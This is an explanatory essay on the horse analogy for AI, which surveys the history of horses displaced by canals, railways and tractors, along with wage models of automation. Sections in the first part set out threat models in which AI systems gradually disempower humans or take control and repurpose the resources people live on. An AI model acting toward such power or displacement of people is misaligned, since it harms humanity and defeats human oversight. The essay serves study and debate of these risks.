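# The horse analogy for AI: losing power to a few people, or losing it altogether

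## What the horse analogy says

The horse analogy compares people in an economy with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to working horses in an economy with engines. People kept horses for thousands of years because they needed the work. Railways took over some of that work, but people still needed horses. Tractors, cars and trucks later did nearly all of it more cheaply, and within about half a century Americans gave up most of their horses. A typical horse's *keep* (its feed, stabling and care) had come to cost more than its work was worth. A person's keep is the cost of subsistence, and the worry is that AI could one day do a person's work for less than that.

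Some writers apply the horse analogy only to jobs. Others think that people who are no longer economically useful would also lose their power, first to the few who own or command AI, and later to AI itself as those few come to depend on it for their decisions. Horses illustrate one of these two stages much better than the other.

### Who plays the horse

The analogy has three roles. The horse does the work, the owner pays for its keep and decides whether to go on paying, and the engine does the same work for less. Writers assign these roles differently, and what people stand to lose depends on who or what is in each role.

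| Version | Horse | Owner | Engine | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Workers | Employers | Machines, including AI | Jobs and wages |
| Property | People without capital | People with capital | AI and robots | Any income of their own |
| Extinction | All humans | AI | Whatever AI uses in place of people | Survival |

Humans still decide what happens to the horses in the labour and property versions, but not in the extinction version. Anyone who relies on the extinction version therefore also has to explain how AI came to be the owner.

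### From jobs to survival

People usually attribute the labour version to Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay that defends the comparison, dates it to 1966, though the Leontief article it cites is from 1982. He was certainly using it by 1979. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), an article based on testimony to the US Congress, uses horses to show a flaw in the standard measure of labour productivity, which divides total output by the number of workers or hours worked. If harvests stay constant while tractors replace horses, output per horse rises every year. The last horses on the farm then look like the most productive ever, even though it makes less and less sense to keep them. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that workers' jobs are safe.

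In the same article, Leontief raised what is still the most common objection to the analogy. "Human beings are not horses," he wrote, since they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted them to vote for shorter working hours and for policies to maintain family incomes.

Leontief put the comparison more starkly in a 1983 paper for the National Academy of Engineering, which Fabius Maximus' *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse* quotes at length. He argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions to perform a task. Many economists assumed that people who lost jobs in one industry would find work in another, perhaps after retraining. Leontief thought this was no more valid than assuming that horses displaced from transport and farming would find other work. He also argued that lower wages would not help for long. A farmer could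 put off buying a tractor by cutting the horses' oats, but tractors would keep improving, and horses need a minimum amount of food.

In a newsletter article of the same year, which Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints in part, Leontief observed that getting rid of horses had caused no political problem, "since horses don't vote". He thought the problem would be harder with people, and that it was essentially about who would receive the income from the machines.

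His 1982 article in *Scientific American* had offered a cheerful example, a prosperous Iowa farm. Half a century earlier the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses, and now they worked much less. Their wage income was perhaps lower, but they lived far better because they owned the machinery and received its earnings. Conversable Economist objects that about nine in ten of that family's neighbours had left farming altogether. In the terms of the analogy, the family that stayed was both horse and owner, and its comfort depended entirely on owning the capital.

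Leontief's fears about unemployment have not been borne out. The US rate was above 10 percent when his 1982 article appeared, and he saw a chronic upward trend, but that trend ended about then. Conversable Economist lists several later periods with unemployment at 5.5 percent or lower, though it acknowledges that inequality grew. Most economists now scoff at the horse comparison, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, and some answer it with *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would, even if it is worse at making everything. On this view, people will always have something to do. But horses had a comparative advantage in some tasks too, so the principle alone is not enough to support the reply.

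The economists' other stock reply is that pessimists commit the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee applied this reply to horses. They noted that in the early 1900s, someone could have accused people who predicted that machines would replace horses of a "lump of equine labor fallacy". The accusation would have seemed right, since the US population of horses and mules had grown sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. But by 1960 about three million horses remained. Long growth in demand for a kind of labour therefore does not show that no machine will ever broadly replace it.

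Even so, Brynjolfsson and McAfee do not expect people to share the horse's fate. They think people will go on wanting some things only from other people, such as hospitality, coaching and live performance. They also note that humans can own capital, vote and revolt. These last three are ways for people to keep a claim on the economy after their labour has lost its value, but they do not make that labour more valuable. The dispute therefore moves from economics to politics, because it depends on whether people would still be able to use these abilities.

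The property version of the analogy divides humanity into people who own capital and people who don't. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17* summarises a passage on this, "Of horses and men", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The passage assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to about the price of the substitute, which may be less than a human needs to live on, and capital earns all the income. People who own capital become very rich, and the rest may have to rely on charity or redistribution. The economist Brad DeLong made the same division in an article on the World Economic Forum's site (2015). By DeLong's reckoning, the United States reached "peak horse" in the 1910s, after which an additional horse was not worth its feed and care. DeLong asked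 what "peak human" would look like for people who own no property.

Matthew Lowenstein, a historian of modern China, moved the analogy from jobs to survival in a working paper presented at the Hoover Institution in 2023. He cast humanity as the horse and AI as the owner, and argued that an AI with goals of its own would have strong economic reasons to put the resources people live on to other uses. It would not need to be hostile to do so, since horse numbers collapsed even though people were fond of horses. *The Decline and Fall of the Horse*, a paper given at the Business History Conference, ends with a similar warning based on Marxist theory and recent writing on AI.

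Andy Jones, one of the first researchers Anthropic hired, made the comparison more recently in *Horses* (December 2025). He applied it to how quickly the company's own model had taken over part of his job.

### The argument in two stages

Joined together, these versions suggest a longer argument. No canonical text states the whole of it, so the following is a reconstruction from parts that different writers have supplied:

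1. AI comes to do nearly all work more cheaply than people.
2. People's power rests largely on being needed.
3. So most people lose power to those who own or command AI.
4. Those who own or command AI must hand decisions to it to keep up with rivals.
5. So they lose power too.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the *first stage*, in which most people lose power to *the few*, the people who own or command the leading AI systems, such as company heads, large shareholders and state leaders. *Power concentration* is the shift of power from most people to the few while humans still hold it. Premises 4 and 5 describe the *second stage*, in which the few also lose power and no human holds it any longer. The argument begins with the roles of the property version and ends with those of the extinction version, which requires AI to change from the engine to the owner at some point in between.

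*Disempowerment* here means losing the ability to command resources or influence what happens. In *relative disempowerment*, a person's share of influence shrinks, though they may live as well as before or better. In *absolute disempowerment*, they cannot secure even basic needs or freedoms. Horses suffered something close to absolute disempowerment. The five premises establish only relative disempowerment for humans, and a further argument is needed to conclude that humans will become destitute or extinct.

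The process they describe is also slow. In *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, with no coordinated seizure of power by AI. A *sudden takeover* would instead involve AI systems seizing control quickly and against human resistance.

Plenty of other recent writing describes something like the first stage. *Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on large global problems, describes AI systems that displace human workers, leave the vast majority with much less economic and political power, and may answer to a tiny number of people with no effective oversight. The argument here depends mostly on premise 2, because if votes and property would protect people whom nobody needs as workers, premise 3 does not follow from premise 1. Leontief's remark about voting already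 raised this objection.

The second stage is more contested, largely because of disagreement about *alignment*, which means an AI system doing what the people it serves want. An AI aligned with its owner may do nothing for anyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects the second stage to happen even if AI is aligned with its developer and user. He thinks people would voluntarily give AI more and more power in a vicious cycle, until AI controlled the future. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that most people could lose power to a few, but finds the final disempowerment of that elite "hard to argue for" if the elite's AI is aligned. His doubt bears on an assumption that the five premises leave unstated, that handing over decisions means losing power. Premise 5 doesn't follow from premise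 4 without that assumption, and someone who delegates to a capable and faithful assistant may end up with more control than before.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the scenario that comes closest to covering both stages in a single text. Robots enter the workforce as legal persons and overtake humans in almost all the work that other AI has not already absorbed. Only a tiny fraction of humans stay economically relevant, by owning robots where that is still allowed. Humans then become a minority of the electorate and have little political power even as a bloc. The order of events is close to that of the two-stage argument, but here humans lose power because robots gain legal standing and outnumber them, whereas in premise 4 the owners give up their decisions under pressure from rivals.

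The history of the horse cannot settle this question, because cars never displaced the people who bought them. It is relevant to premises 1 to 3, since engines came to do nearly all of a horse's work for less, the horse's place in the economy depended on being needed, and its owner decided its fate. Even for these premises, the analogy is loose, because horses had no power to lose, only their owners' reasons for keeping them. The history gives no direct support for premises 4 and 5, because a farmer who bought a tractor used it for pulling and still decided what to sow.

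Writers who believe in the second stage therefore look for other precedents. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), uses the landed aristocracy. It entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, and within one or two centuries it was a minor force at best. The aristocrats lost their position to other people, but unlike horses, they were owners when the change began.

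## How horses lost their work

Horses lost their work late and, on farms, slowly, after more than a century in which demand for them had mostly grown.

### A century of rising demand

England's great age of canals began around 1750. A horse can pull a far heavier load in a boat than in a cart, though the size of the gain depends on the road and the speed. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts it at 50 times. London Canal Museum's *18th century goods transport* gives 50 tonnes by boat against at most 2 tonnes by cart, a gain of at least 25 times. Hebert's *Horse Power* reprints the engineer Thomas Tredgold's estimates of how much one horse could move in a day. At 2.5 miles per hour, it could move 520 tons one mile on a canal and 14 tons on a good level road, a gain of 37 times. The gain fell to about 20 times at 3 miles per hour, and to little more than double at 9.

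Canals made carriage cheap, which led people to send much more freight, and Britain's total demand for horses rose or at least held steady. Some observers had expected canals to leave the country with far fewer transport horses, but they committed the lump of labour fallacy by assuming that the amount of freight was fixed. It is unclear whether the number of horses rose along the canal routes themselves.

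Railways looked like a greater threat to horses' work, because a locomotive needs no horse. *A horse-drawn society* (2008), an essay on Victorian transport, reports that when the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of coaches running between the two cities fell from 29 in early 1830 to four in early 1831 and one two years later. Coaches lost passengers because the train was faster and cheaper. According to a contemporary account, the Annual Register's *The benefits of railways*, the train took an hour and three-quarters instead of four hours, and an inside seat cost five shillings instead of ten. The one surviving coach mainly carried parcels. Towns that had depended on the coaching trade suffered too. Doncaster had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, five years after the railway came.

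Trains could go only where there were rails, and somebody had to get people and goods to and from the stations. "Without carriages and carts the railways would have been like stranded whales," wrote the historian F.M.L. Thompson. Between 1851 and 1901, the number of horses in commercial passenger transport in Britain rose from 103,000 to 464,000, and the number pulling freight vehicles rose from 161,000 to 702,000, making the combined total 4.4 times as large. Horses also became more expensive. In 1872 the London and South Western Railway was paying 23 percent more for the same type of horse than it had five years earlier.

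Rail traffic grew faster still. Between 1850 and 1900, the British network tripled in length and its freight rose from 38 million to 420 million tons a year (Ville 2004, *Transport*). There were therefore far fewer freight horses per ton of rail freight, and their numbers grew only because the freight grew so much. Railways were only part of the reason horse numbers grew, since towns were also growing and their horse buses and trams had little to do with trains. A single horse bus needed 11 horses a day.

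Railways kept using horses well into the age of the motor vehicle. *The Shock of the Old* (Edgerton, 2008) notes that in 1924 Britain's largest railway company had about 10,000 horses, as many as it had locomotives, and just over 1,000 motor vehicles. Armies used horses even longer. The German army had 590,000 horses in 1939 and 1.2 million at the beginning of 1945.

### The fall in American numbers

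The United States has the best-known figures for the decline, but the date and size of the peak depend on which animals one counts. The table below uses agricultural census figures compiled by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* and *Horses and Mules*. The censuses cover only animals on farms, including ponies and colts. They include donkeys only between 1850 and 1880, when the census counted them with mules.

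| Census year | Horses (millions) | Mules (millions) | Both (millions) | Both, compared with 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 19.8 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 5% lower |
| 1920 | 19.8 | 5.4 | 25.2 | – |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 18.9 | 25% lower |
| 1940 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 13.9 | 45% lower |
| 1950 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 70% lower |
| 1959 | not separate | not separate | 3.0 | 88% lower |

Censuses differ slightly in the month of the count and the minimum age of the animals counted, but not enough to matter here. The common claim that numbers had fallen 70 percent by 1950 is correct, though the accompanying figure of 85 percent by 1960 slightly understates the decline. The claim that numbers peaked above 25 million is also correct, even counting only horses and mules.

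Other series peak in different years. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) uses annual estimates for horses and mules on farms, which peak at 26.7 million in 1918, between two censuses. Edgerton's peak of more than 21 million farm animals in 1915 appears to leave out mules.

These series all omit horses kept off farms, such as those in cities and mines. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million such horses in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. Adding them to the farm censuses gives about 27.5 million animals in 1910, the same total that The Victorian Web takes from the historian Ann Norton Greene, and about 27.4 million in 1920. So the population was roughly level across the 1910s, with fewer horses in cities and more mules on farms.

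Horses disappeared from cities much faster than from farms. Almost nine in ten American horses that were not on farms were gone within fifteen years. In London, according to Working Animals, horse buses and horse trams had vanished by 1915. But American farms had only 12 percent fewer horses and mules in the 1925 census than in 1920. There were about 246,000 tractors in 1920, and they did not outnumber farm horses and mules until the 1950s. The 1954 census, which Southeast AgNet (2026) cites, found about 4.7 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules.

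### Why farms took decades

Early tractors could do only part of a horse's job. Those of the 1900s were enormous and modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough, harrow and drive stationary equipment by a belt, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops or power a machine towed behind them. In 1915 a tractor manufacturer assured farmers in a sales booklet that "some horses will always have to be kept" for the light jobs.

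Olmstead and Rhode trace how engineers removed these limits one after another. The Bull of 1913 was the first small, agile tractor, and Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first to be mass-produced. The Farmall of 1924 could work among growing row crops and was one of the first tractors with a power take-off, a shaft that drives the machine being towed. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, let tractors haul loads along roads, which had been horses' work. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them. Even air filters mattered. Roy Bainer, an early tractor owner who became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that without good filters the engine lost power and needed its valves repaired within a year. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses.

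In 1940, 53 percent of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19 percent had both, and under 5 percent had only a tractor. The remaining 24 percent had neither, and many of them probably hired contractors who brought their own machines. Counting farms overstates the importance of horses, because the larger farms had bought tractors first. Tractors already supplied almost two-thirds of the pulling power on farms in 1940, up from 11 percent in 1920.

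Tractors also depended on other inventions and on public works. Lowenstein stresses that farmers needed roads good enough to get produce to market without a horse, trucks to carry it, and combine harvesters, which cut and thresh grain in one pass. Lowenstein says the roads weren't really in place until after the war. Olmstead and Rhode don't make this point about roads, but they cite a finding that in the wheat belt of the 1920s and 1930s, a tractor's profitability depended on whether the farmer also adopted a combine.

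To measure what drove the spread of tractors, they compared US states at intervals from 1920 to 1959. Larger farms were more likely to have tractors, and having a tractor led farmers to work more land. Yet growth in cropland per farm explained only about 8 percent of the rise in tractor ownership, which they measured by the logarithm of the odds that a farm had one. Falling tractor and fuel costs relative to wages explained another 22 percent. Most of the rise was associated only with the passage of time, so the regression can't separate the effect of better machines from that of wider knowledge of them or anything else that changed nationwide. The speed with which farmers took up each new design is better evidence that improvements in the machines drove the spread.

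Falling horse prices also slowed the switch to tractors. As tractors improved, horses lost value, and by 1925 a mature horse was worth less than half its 1915 price, adjusted for inflation. Cheaper horses and feed kept horse farming competitive for a time, which is why earlier historians who compared costs kept finding little difference between horses and tractors. Olmstead and Rhode argue that those historians mistook a temporary adjustment for a lasting balance.

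In one southern region, only 1.3 percent of farms had tractors in 1925, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Caterpillar's dealers in California shipped the horses they had taken in part payment for tractors to the South, to reduce the local supply. Southern farmers could therefore buy cheap horses just as tractors suited to cotton were coming onto the market.

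### How the numbers fell

Horses work for many years, so a farmer who has decided against them may still own several. The decision shows up first in breeding. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a mature horse with the cost of rearing a colt to age three. They were tempted to call the ratio of price to cost "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which compares an asset's market price with the cost of producing another. When the ratio is below one, buying a mature horse is cheaper than raising a new one.

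Breeders responded strongly to this ratio. A permanent 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the total stock by roughly 7 to 9 percent. Breeding dropped sharply in the late 1910s and early 1920s, when most farmers had never owned a tractor. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) peaked around 1915, then typically fell by more than two-thirds by the mid-1920s.

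Census figures support this. The number of horses under two years old on American farms fell 57 percent between 1920 and 1925, from 2.5 million to 1.1 million, while the total number of horses fell only 17 percent. In the mid-1920s, Time reported, the Department of Agriculture advised farmers to breed more mares. In its 1931 yearbook, the department warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million horse and mule colts needed each year to maintain the population. Breeding briefly recovered somewhat during the Depression, when fewer farmers could afford a tractor.

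With so few young animals, the average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. By the mid-1920s, horses usually made up between 15 and 30 percent of farmers' new investment in power, though in 1930 animals still supplied 60 percent of the power in use. Anyone who looked only at the animals at work would therefore have dated the shift away from horses a decade or two too late.

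Most of these animals did not go to slaughter, at least at first. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a USDA report, compares the number "disappearing" from farms each year with the number killed in federally inspected plants. In 1940, 314,000 disappeared from farms, and the plants killed about 19,000, equal to 6 percent of that number. The share rose after the war and peaked at just under 49 percent in 1956. Most of the meat was fed to dogs and cats.

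These percentages are rough because Csorba's count of "disappearing" animals is the net fall in the farm population, which leaves out animals that died or left but were replaced by colts. The 1940 census found about 900,000 colts aged between 3 and 27 months, which suggests that about 450,000 were joining the herd each year. If so, more than 750,000 animals died or left farms in 1940, and inspected slaughter accounted for only 2 or 3 percent of them. Slaughter outside inspected plants would raise that share by an unknown amount. Olmstead and Rhode think affection partly explains the low number, since many farmers kept their old horses after buying a machine.

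British horses fared worse. Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse* quotes an animal charity's 1952 report that 719,500 farm horses had been slaughtered since 1939. The charity also estimated that Britain's equine population had fallen by 1.5 million in 14 years. The slow American decline through less breeding therefore did not happen everywhere.

The last American farm horses had little to do. Csorba found that about a third of farms still used horses or mules for at least one day of work in 1956, but two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days that year. By 1999 the number of horses and other equines in the United States had recovered to 5.3 million, nearly all of them kept for recreation.

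The tractor displaced people too. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it was saving the work of at least 1.7 million farm workers, equal to 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Some of the work saved had been looking after horses. Many people who left farming could take jobs elsewhere, and Csorba thought that such jobs had sped up the merging of small farms. Horses had no other work to move to, because their work in the cities had already disappeared.

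### Partial and general substitutes

Railways replaced horses on long journeys but could not handle short ones, so their growth created more work for horses than it destroyed. Motor vehicles and tractors could eventually do nearly everything that people had used horses for. After that, economic growth no longer increased demand for horses.

At the time, people could not easily tell whether the tractor would replace some of the horse's work or all of it. Lowenstein notes that people had already predicted that canals, railways and even bicycles would replace the horse, and had overestimated each time how easily technology could do so. A farmer with an early tractor in 1915 had good reason to think of it as another partial substitute, since horses still did the weeding and hauling. The tractor became a general substitute gradually, over two or three decades, as better wheels, hitches and filters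 each let it take over another task from horses.

Britain's railway companies went through both phases. According to *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016), they owned 27,826 horses for haulage and shunting in 1913 and 9,077 in 1945. The last one retired in 1967. Goods still had to get to and from the station, but by then lorries could carry them.

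## When work no longer pays for the worker's keep

The two-stage argument starts from the premise that AI will do nearly all work more cheaply than people. Horses fell out of use because their work no longer paid for their keep. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to a passage on the page *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. All of them could have stayed in work at some wage, according to the same passage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. Whether people could end up in the same position depends on whether their work would earn enough to live on.

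### What comparative advantage guarantees

Machines cannot have a comparative advantage over people in everything, although some predictions about robots assume they will. If a robot gives up less cooking than a person does to clean a room, it must give up more cleaning than a person does to cook a meal. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, call the assumption nonsensical and conclude that most workers will still have useful tasks, even alongside much more capable robots.

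History also supports their view. The machines of the early nineteenth century could replace only a limited range of human activities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products created new industries, so a handloom weaver's child could become a telegraph operator. But by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with the rise in productivity.

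Economists usually argue that machines lower prices, which leaves consumers with money to spend on other things, and that this spending creates work for anyone the machines displaced. In *What would “peak human” look like?*, DeLong complained that this argument would have been just as convincing about horses, and would have implied that they would always have enough work to earn their oats and grooming. DeLong thinks people fared better because every earlier machine, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed a human brain to control it. Machines that replaced muscles and fingers therefore made brains more valuable, but AI replaces some of the brain's work as well.

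*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to show where comparative advantage stops helping. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is a ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but each acre the horse ploughs means 5 fewer ton-miles hauled, while each acre the tractor ploughs means 10 fewer. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

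Suppose a farmer has one horse and one tractor, three acres to plough every day, and customers for any spare haulage. Without the horse, the tractor spends three-fifths of the day ploughing and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30. The horse adds 10 ton-miles of haulage a day, and the farmer should keep it only if that haulage sells for more than the horse's upkeep. If upkeep costs 60 cents a day, the horse is worth keeping when haulage sells for 7 cents a ton-mile but not when it sells for 5, even though its comparative advantage is the same at both prices.

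A better tractor would not change the figure of 10 ton-miles. If it were twice as fast at both jobs, the horse would save it half as much time, but the tractor would haul twice as much in that time. The danger to the horse is that haulage gets cheaper as more and better tractors compete for freight, so 10 ton-miles pay for less of the horse's keep.

Mokyr and colleagues partly allow for wages that don't cover a worker's keep. They think some groups of workers may need redistributed income on top of their wages, and that governments may have to provide more food, housing, education and health care. Comparative advantage supports their prediction that people will have useful tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that those tasks will pay enough to live on.

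### Why cheaper hay did not save the horse

The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep. They would still have been worth having if the value of their work had fallen no faster than the cost of keeping them. A reader raised this puzzle in the comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, and the writer suggested that the answer lay in the horse's other costs, since tractors did not reduce the cost of stabling, veterinary care or the farmer's time.

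The writer's only figure for feed's share of a horse's daily upkeep is a chatbot's estimate of half or less. If that is right, halving the price of feed would have cut the total cost of upkeep by at most a quarter. A horse that had been barely worth keeping would still have lost its owner money if the value of its work fell by more than a quarter.

Another commenter thought horses had also become less productive, at least off the farm, because towns had rebuilt their roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse. Similarly, a person whose job consists mainly of communicating with colleagues may get less done if AI systems replace nearly all of those colleagues, even though the person is just as capable as before.

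AI could lower the cost of keeping a person by more than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse, because it could make many more kinds of goods and services cheaper. This weakens the analogy. But some necessities depend on resources that AI also uses. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making basic goods less affordable even as total output grows.

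### A wage model with two technologies

The essay's writer also sketched a model in which workers and robots compete for capital. Output comes from two technologies:

output = A_h L^α K_h^(1−α) + A_r K_r

The first term is the output of people (L) working with equipment (K_h), such as office workers with computers. The second is the output of fully automated capital (K_r), which needs no workers. A_h and A_r measure how productive the two technologies are. The exponent α is labour's share of the income from the human technology, which economists traditionally put at about two-thirds.

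Investors put capital wherever it earns most. As long as they use both technologies, an extra unit of capital must therefore earn the same in each:

(1−α) A_h (L/K_h)^α = A_r

Rearranging this gives the amount of equipment per worker:

K_h/L = [(1−α) A_h/A_r]^(1/α)

In a competitive market, the wage equals the output added by one more worker, which is α A_h (K_h/L)^(1−α). Substituting the amount of equipment per worker and dropping the constants gives:

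wage ∝ A_h (A_h/A_r)^((1−α)/α)

Better tools raise the wage directly, through A_h. Better robots lower it, because investors move capital out of tools and into robots. In terms of growth rates:

wage growth = [growth of A_h − (1−α) × growth of A_r] / α

Wages hold steady only if A_h grows at (1−α) times the rate of A_r, which is a third as fast when α is two-thirds. The table shows what happens if A_r grows by 10 percent a year.

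| Yearly growth of A_h | Yearly change in wages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3.5% | Wages halve in about 20 years |
| 2% | −2% | Wages halve in about 35 years |
| 3.3% | 0 | Wages hold steady |
| 5% | +2.5% | Wages double in about 28 years |

In the 2 percent case, people's technology keeps improving, but their wages fall because equipment per worker shrinks by about 12 percent a year. Horses were worse off still. The writer guesses that the equivalent of A_h for horses hardly changed between 1910 and 1960.

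The model has a single product and no task that only people can do, so automated production never creates work for anyone. All workers are identical, and no resources, such as land, are scarce. The model also leaves out the cost of living, so it can show wages falling but not whether they fall below what a worker needs to live on. It takes the two growth rates as given, although governments and firms could choose to develop tools for people faster. The model applies only once robots are productive enough to attract investment. Before that, all new capital goes into tools and raises wages.

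*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a similar pair of opposing effects on labour income in an economy close to full automation. The set of tasks that need people keeps shrinking, while AI makes people more productive at the tasks that remain.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Economists have also built fuller models with many different tasks. The best known is in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. In this model, all work consists of small tasks that differ in complexity, and machines take over the simplest first. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is of limited use without doing more of the rest.

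In this model, automation raises wages at first. Machines make the output of simple tasks abundant, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But as machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the few that remain, until there are too many people for those tasks and some must do work that machines can also do. Everyone's wage then falls to what a unit of capital would earn.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages hit their floor once the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks exceeds capital per worker. The simulations start with about 61 percent of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per worker. Without further investment, wages would hit the floor when machines could do 82 percent of tasks. New investment delays that point, so they describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. They simulated four versions of it.

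| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Keep rising, while output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then slow progress on harder tasks | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

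In the baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse and then stay flat while output grows by 18 percent a year. The model's parameters imply that wages settle at a little over a third of their starting level. A third of the average American wage would be a disaster for most families but might still cover bare subsistence. The simulations do not show that people's work would stop covering the cost of their keep, as horses' work did.

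Adding a scarce resource to the model makes the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assumed that a fixed supply of minerals earned a tenth of all income, wages peaked after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour was no longer scarce after 25 years. The eventual wage floor was also lower, at 0.14 units of output instead of 0.5. Automating research has the opposite effect, because faster technical progress raises the return to everything, including labour. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but did not combine them in one model.

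Korinek and Suh also answer the point about new occupations. Prompt engineering is a new job, but it consists of old tasks such as deciding what one wants, writing a request, and reading and judging the result. Once AI can do all the small tasks, it can also do any new job made up of them.

### The case that wages hold up

The strongest recent work on the other side is Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AGI arrives and that *compute*, the total computing power available, grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work such as crafts or hospitality. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

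Comparative advantage does not stop wages from falling below the cost of a worker's keep. If AI did some of the essential tasks and people did the others, AI's output would keep growing while people's stayed fixed, and the tasks left to people would hold back the whole economy. AI therefore has to do those tasks as well. Similarly, in trade theory, a large country that trades with a small one makes both goods and so sets their relative price, much as the tractor both ploughed and hauled.

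Even so, wages do not fall to zero. Someone who does a job frees the compute that AI would have needed for it to produce something else. If that compute could produce $300 worth of goods, the person can earn $300. But the number of workers is fixed while compute keeps growing, so labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo goes further and argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy already uses its workers where they produce most, so the move could not raise total output. The workers must therefore produce at least as much outside the zone, and are paid accordingly.

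Restrepo's argument would not have saved horses, because a tractor-free zone would still have needed fields, and tractor farmers would have bid for the same land. He accepts that the argument fails if production depends on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. The combined total of wages and income from those resources would still rise, but that is little help to someone who owns none of them. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

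This also explains why wages can fall in the two-technology model. Workers need equipment, and in a zone without robots they would have to pay investors as much for it as the investors could earn from robots. Workers who owned their equipment could carry on as before.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers would benefit. In *Discussion*, their published reply to Restrepo, they point out that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas the economy is already partly automated. Moving from partial to full automation could still lower wages. In the past, wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also think scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could keep limiting growth.

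Restrepo's result concerns total wages, so many individuals could lose even if he is right. Wages adjust gradually if a shortage of compute limits automation, but if the obstacle is a missing algorithm, its discovery can suddenly cut the pay for a skill. His argument still implies that workers as a group could support themselves, provided that their old wages covered their living costs and those costs do not rise.

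### Work that requires a person

Horses kept the jobs that require a horse, such as racing and pony rides. Some work likewise requires a human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional athletes, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which society may reserve for people even when machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep growing.

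People may not keep these jobs forever. Korinek and Suh note that it would be hard to justify keeping human judges if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, and that people may one day struggle to tell a robot priest from a human one. Restrepo doubts that parents would turn down much better medical care for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch".

The number of such jobs also matters. In 1999, recreation supported only about a fifth as many horses and other equines in the United States as farms had kept in 1920. Governments could reserve more work for people, but at a growing cost. In one simulation, Korinek and Suh let a planner slow automation from year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario to maximise wage growth. Wages grew exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produced only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

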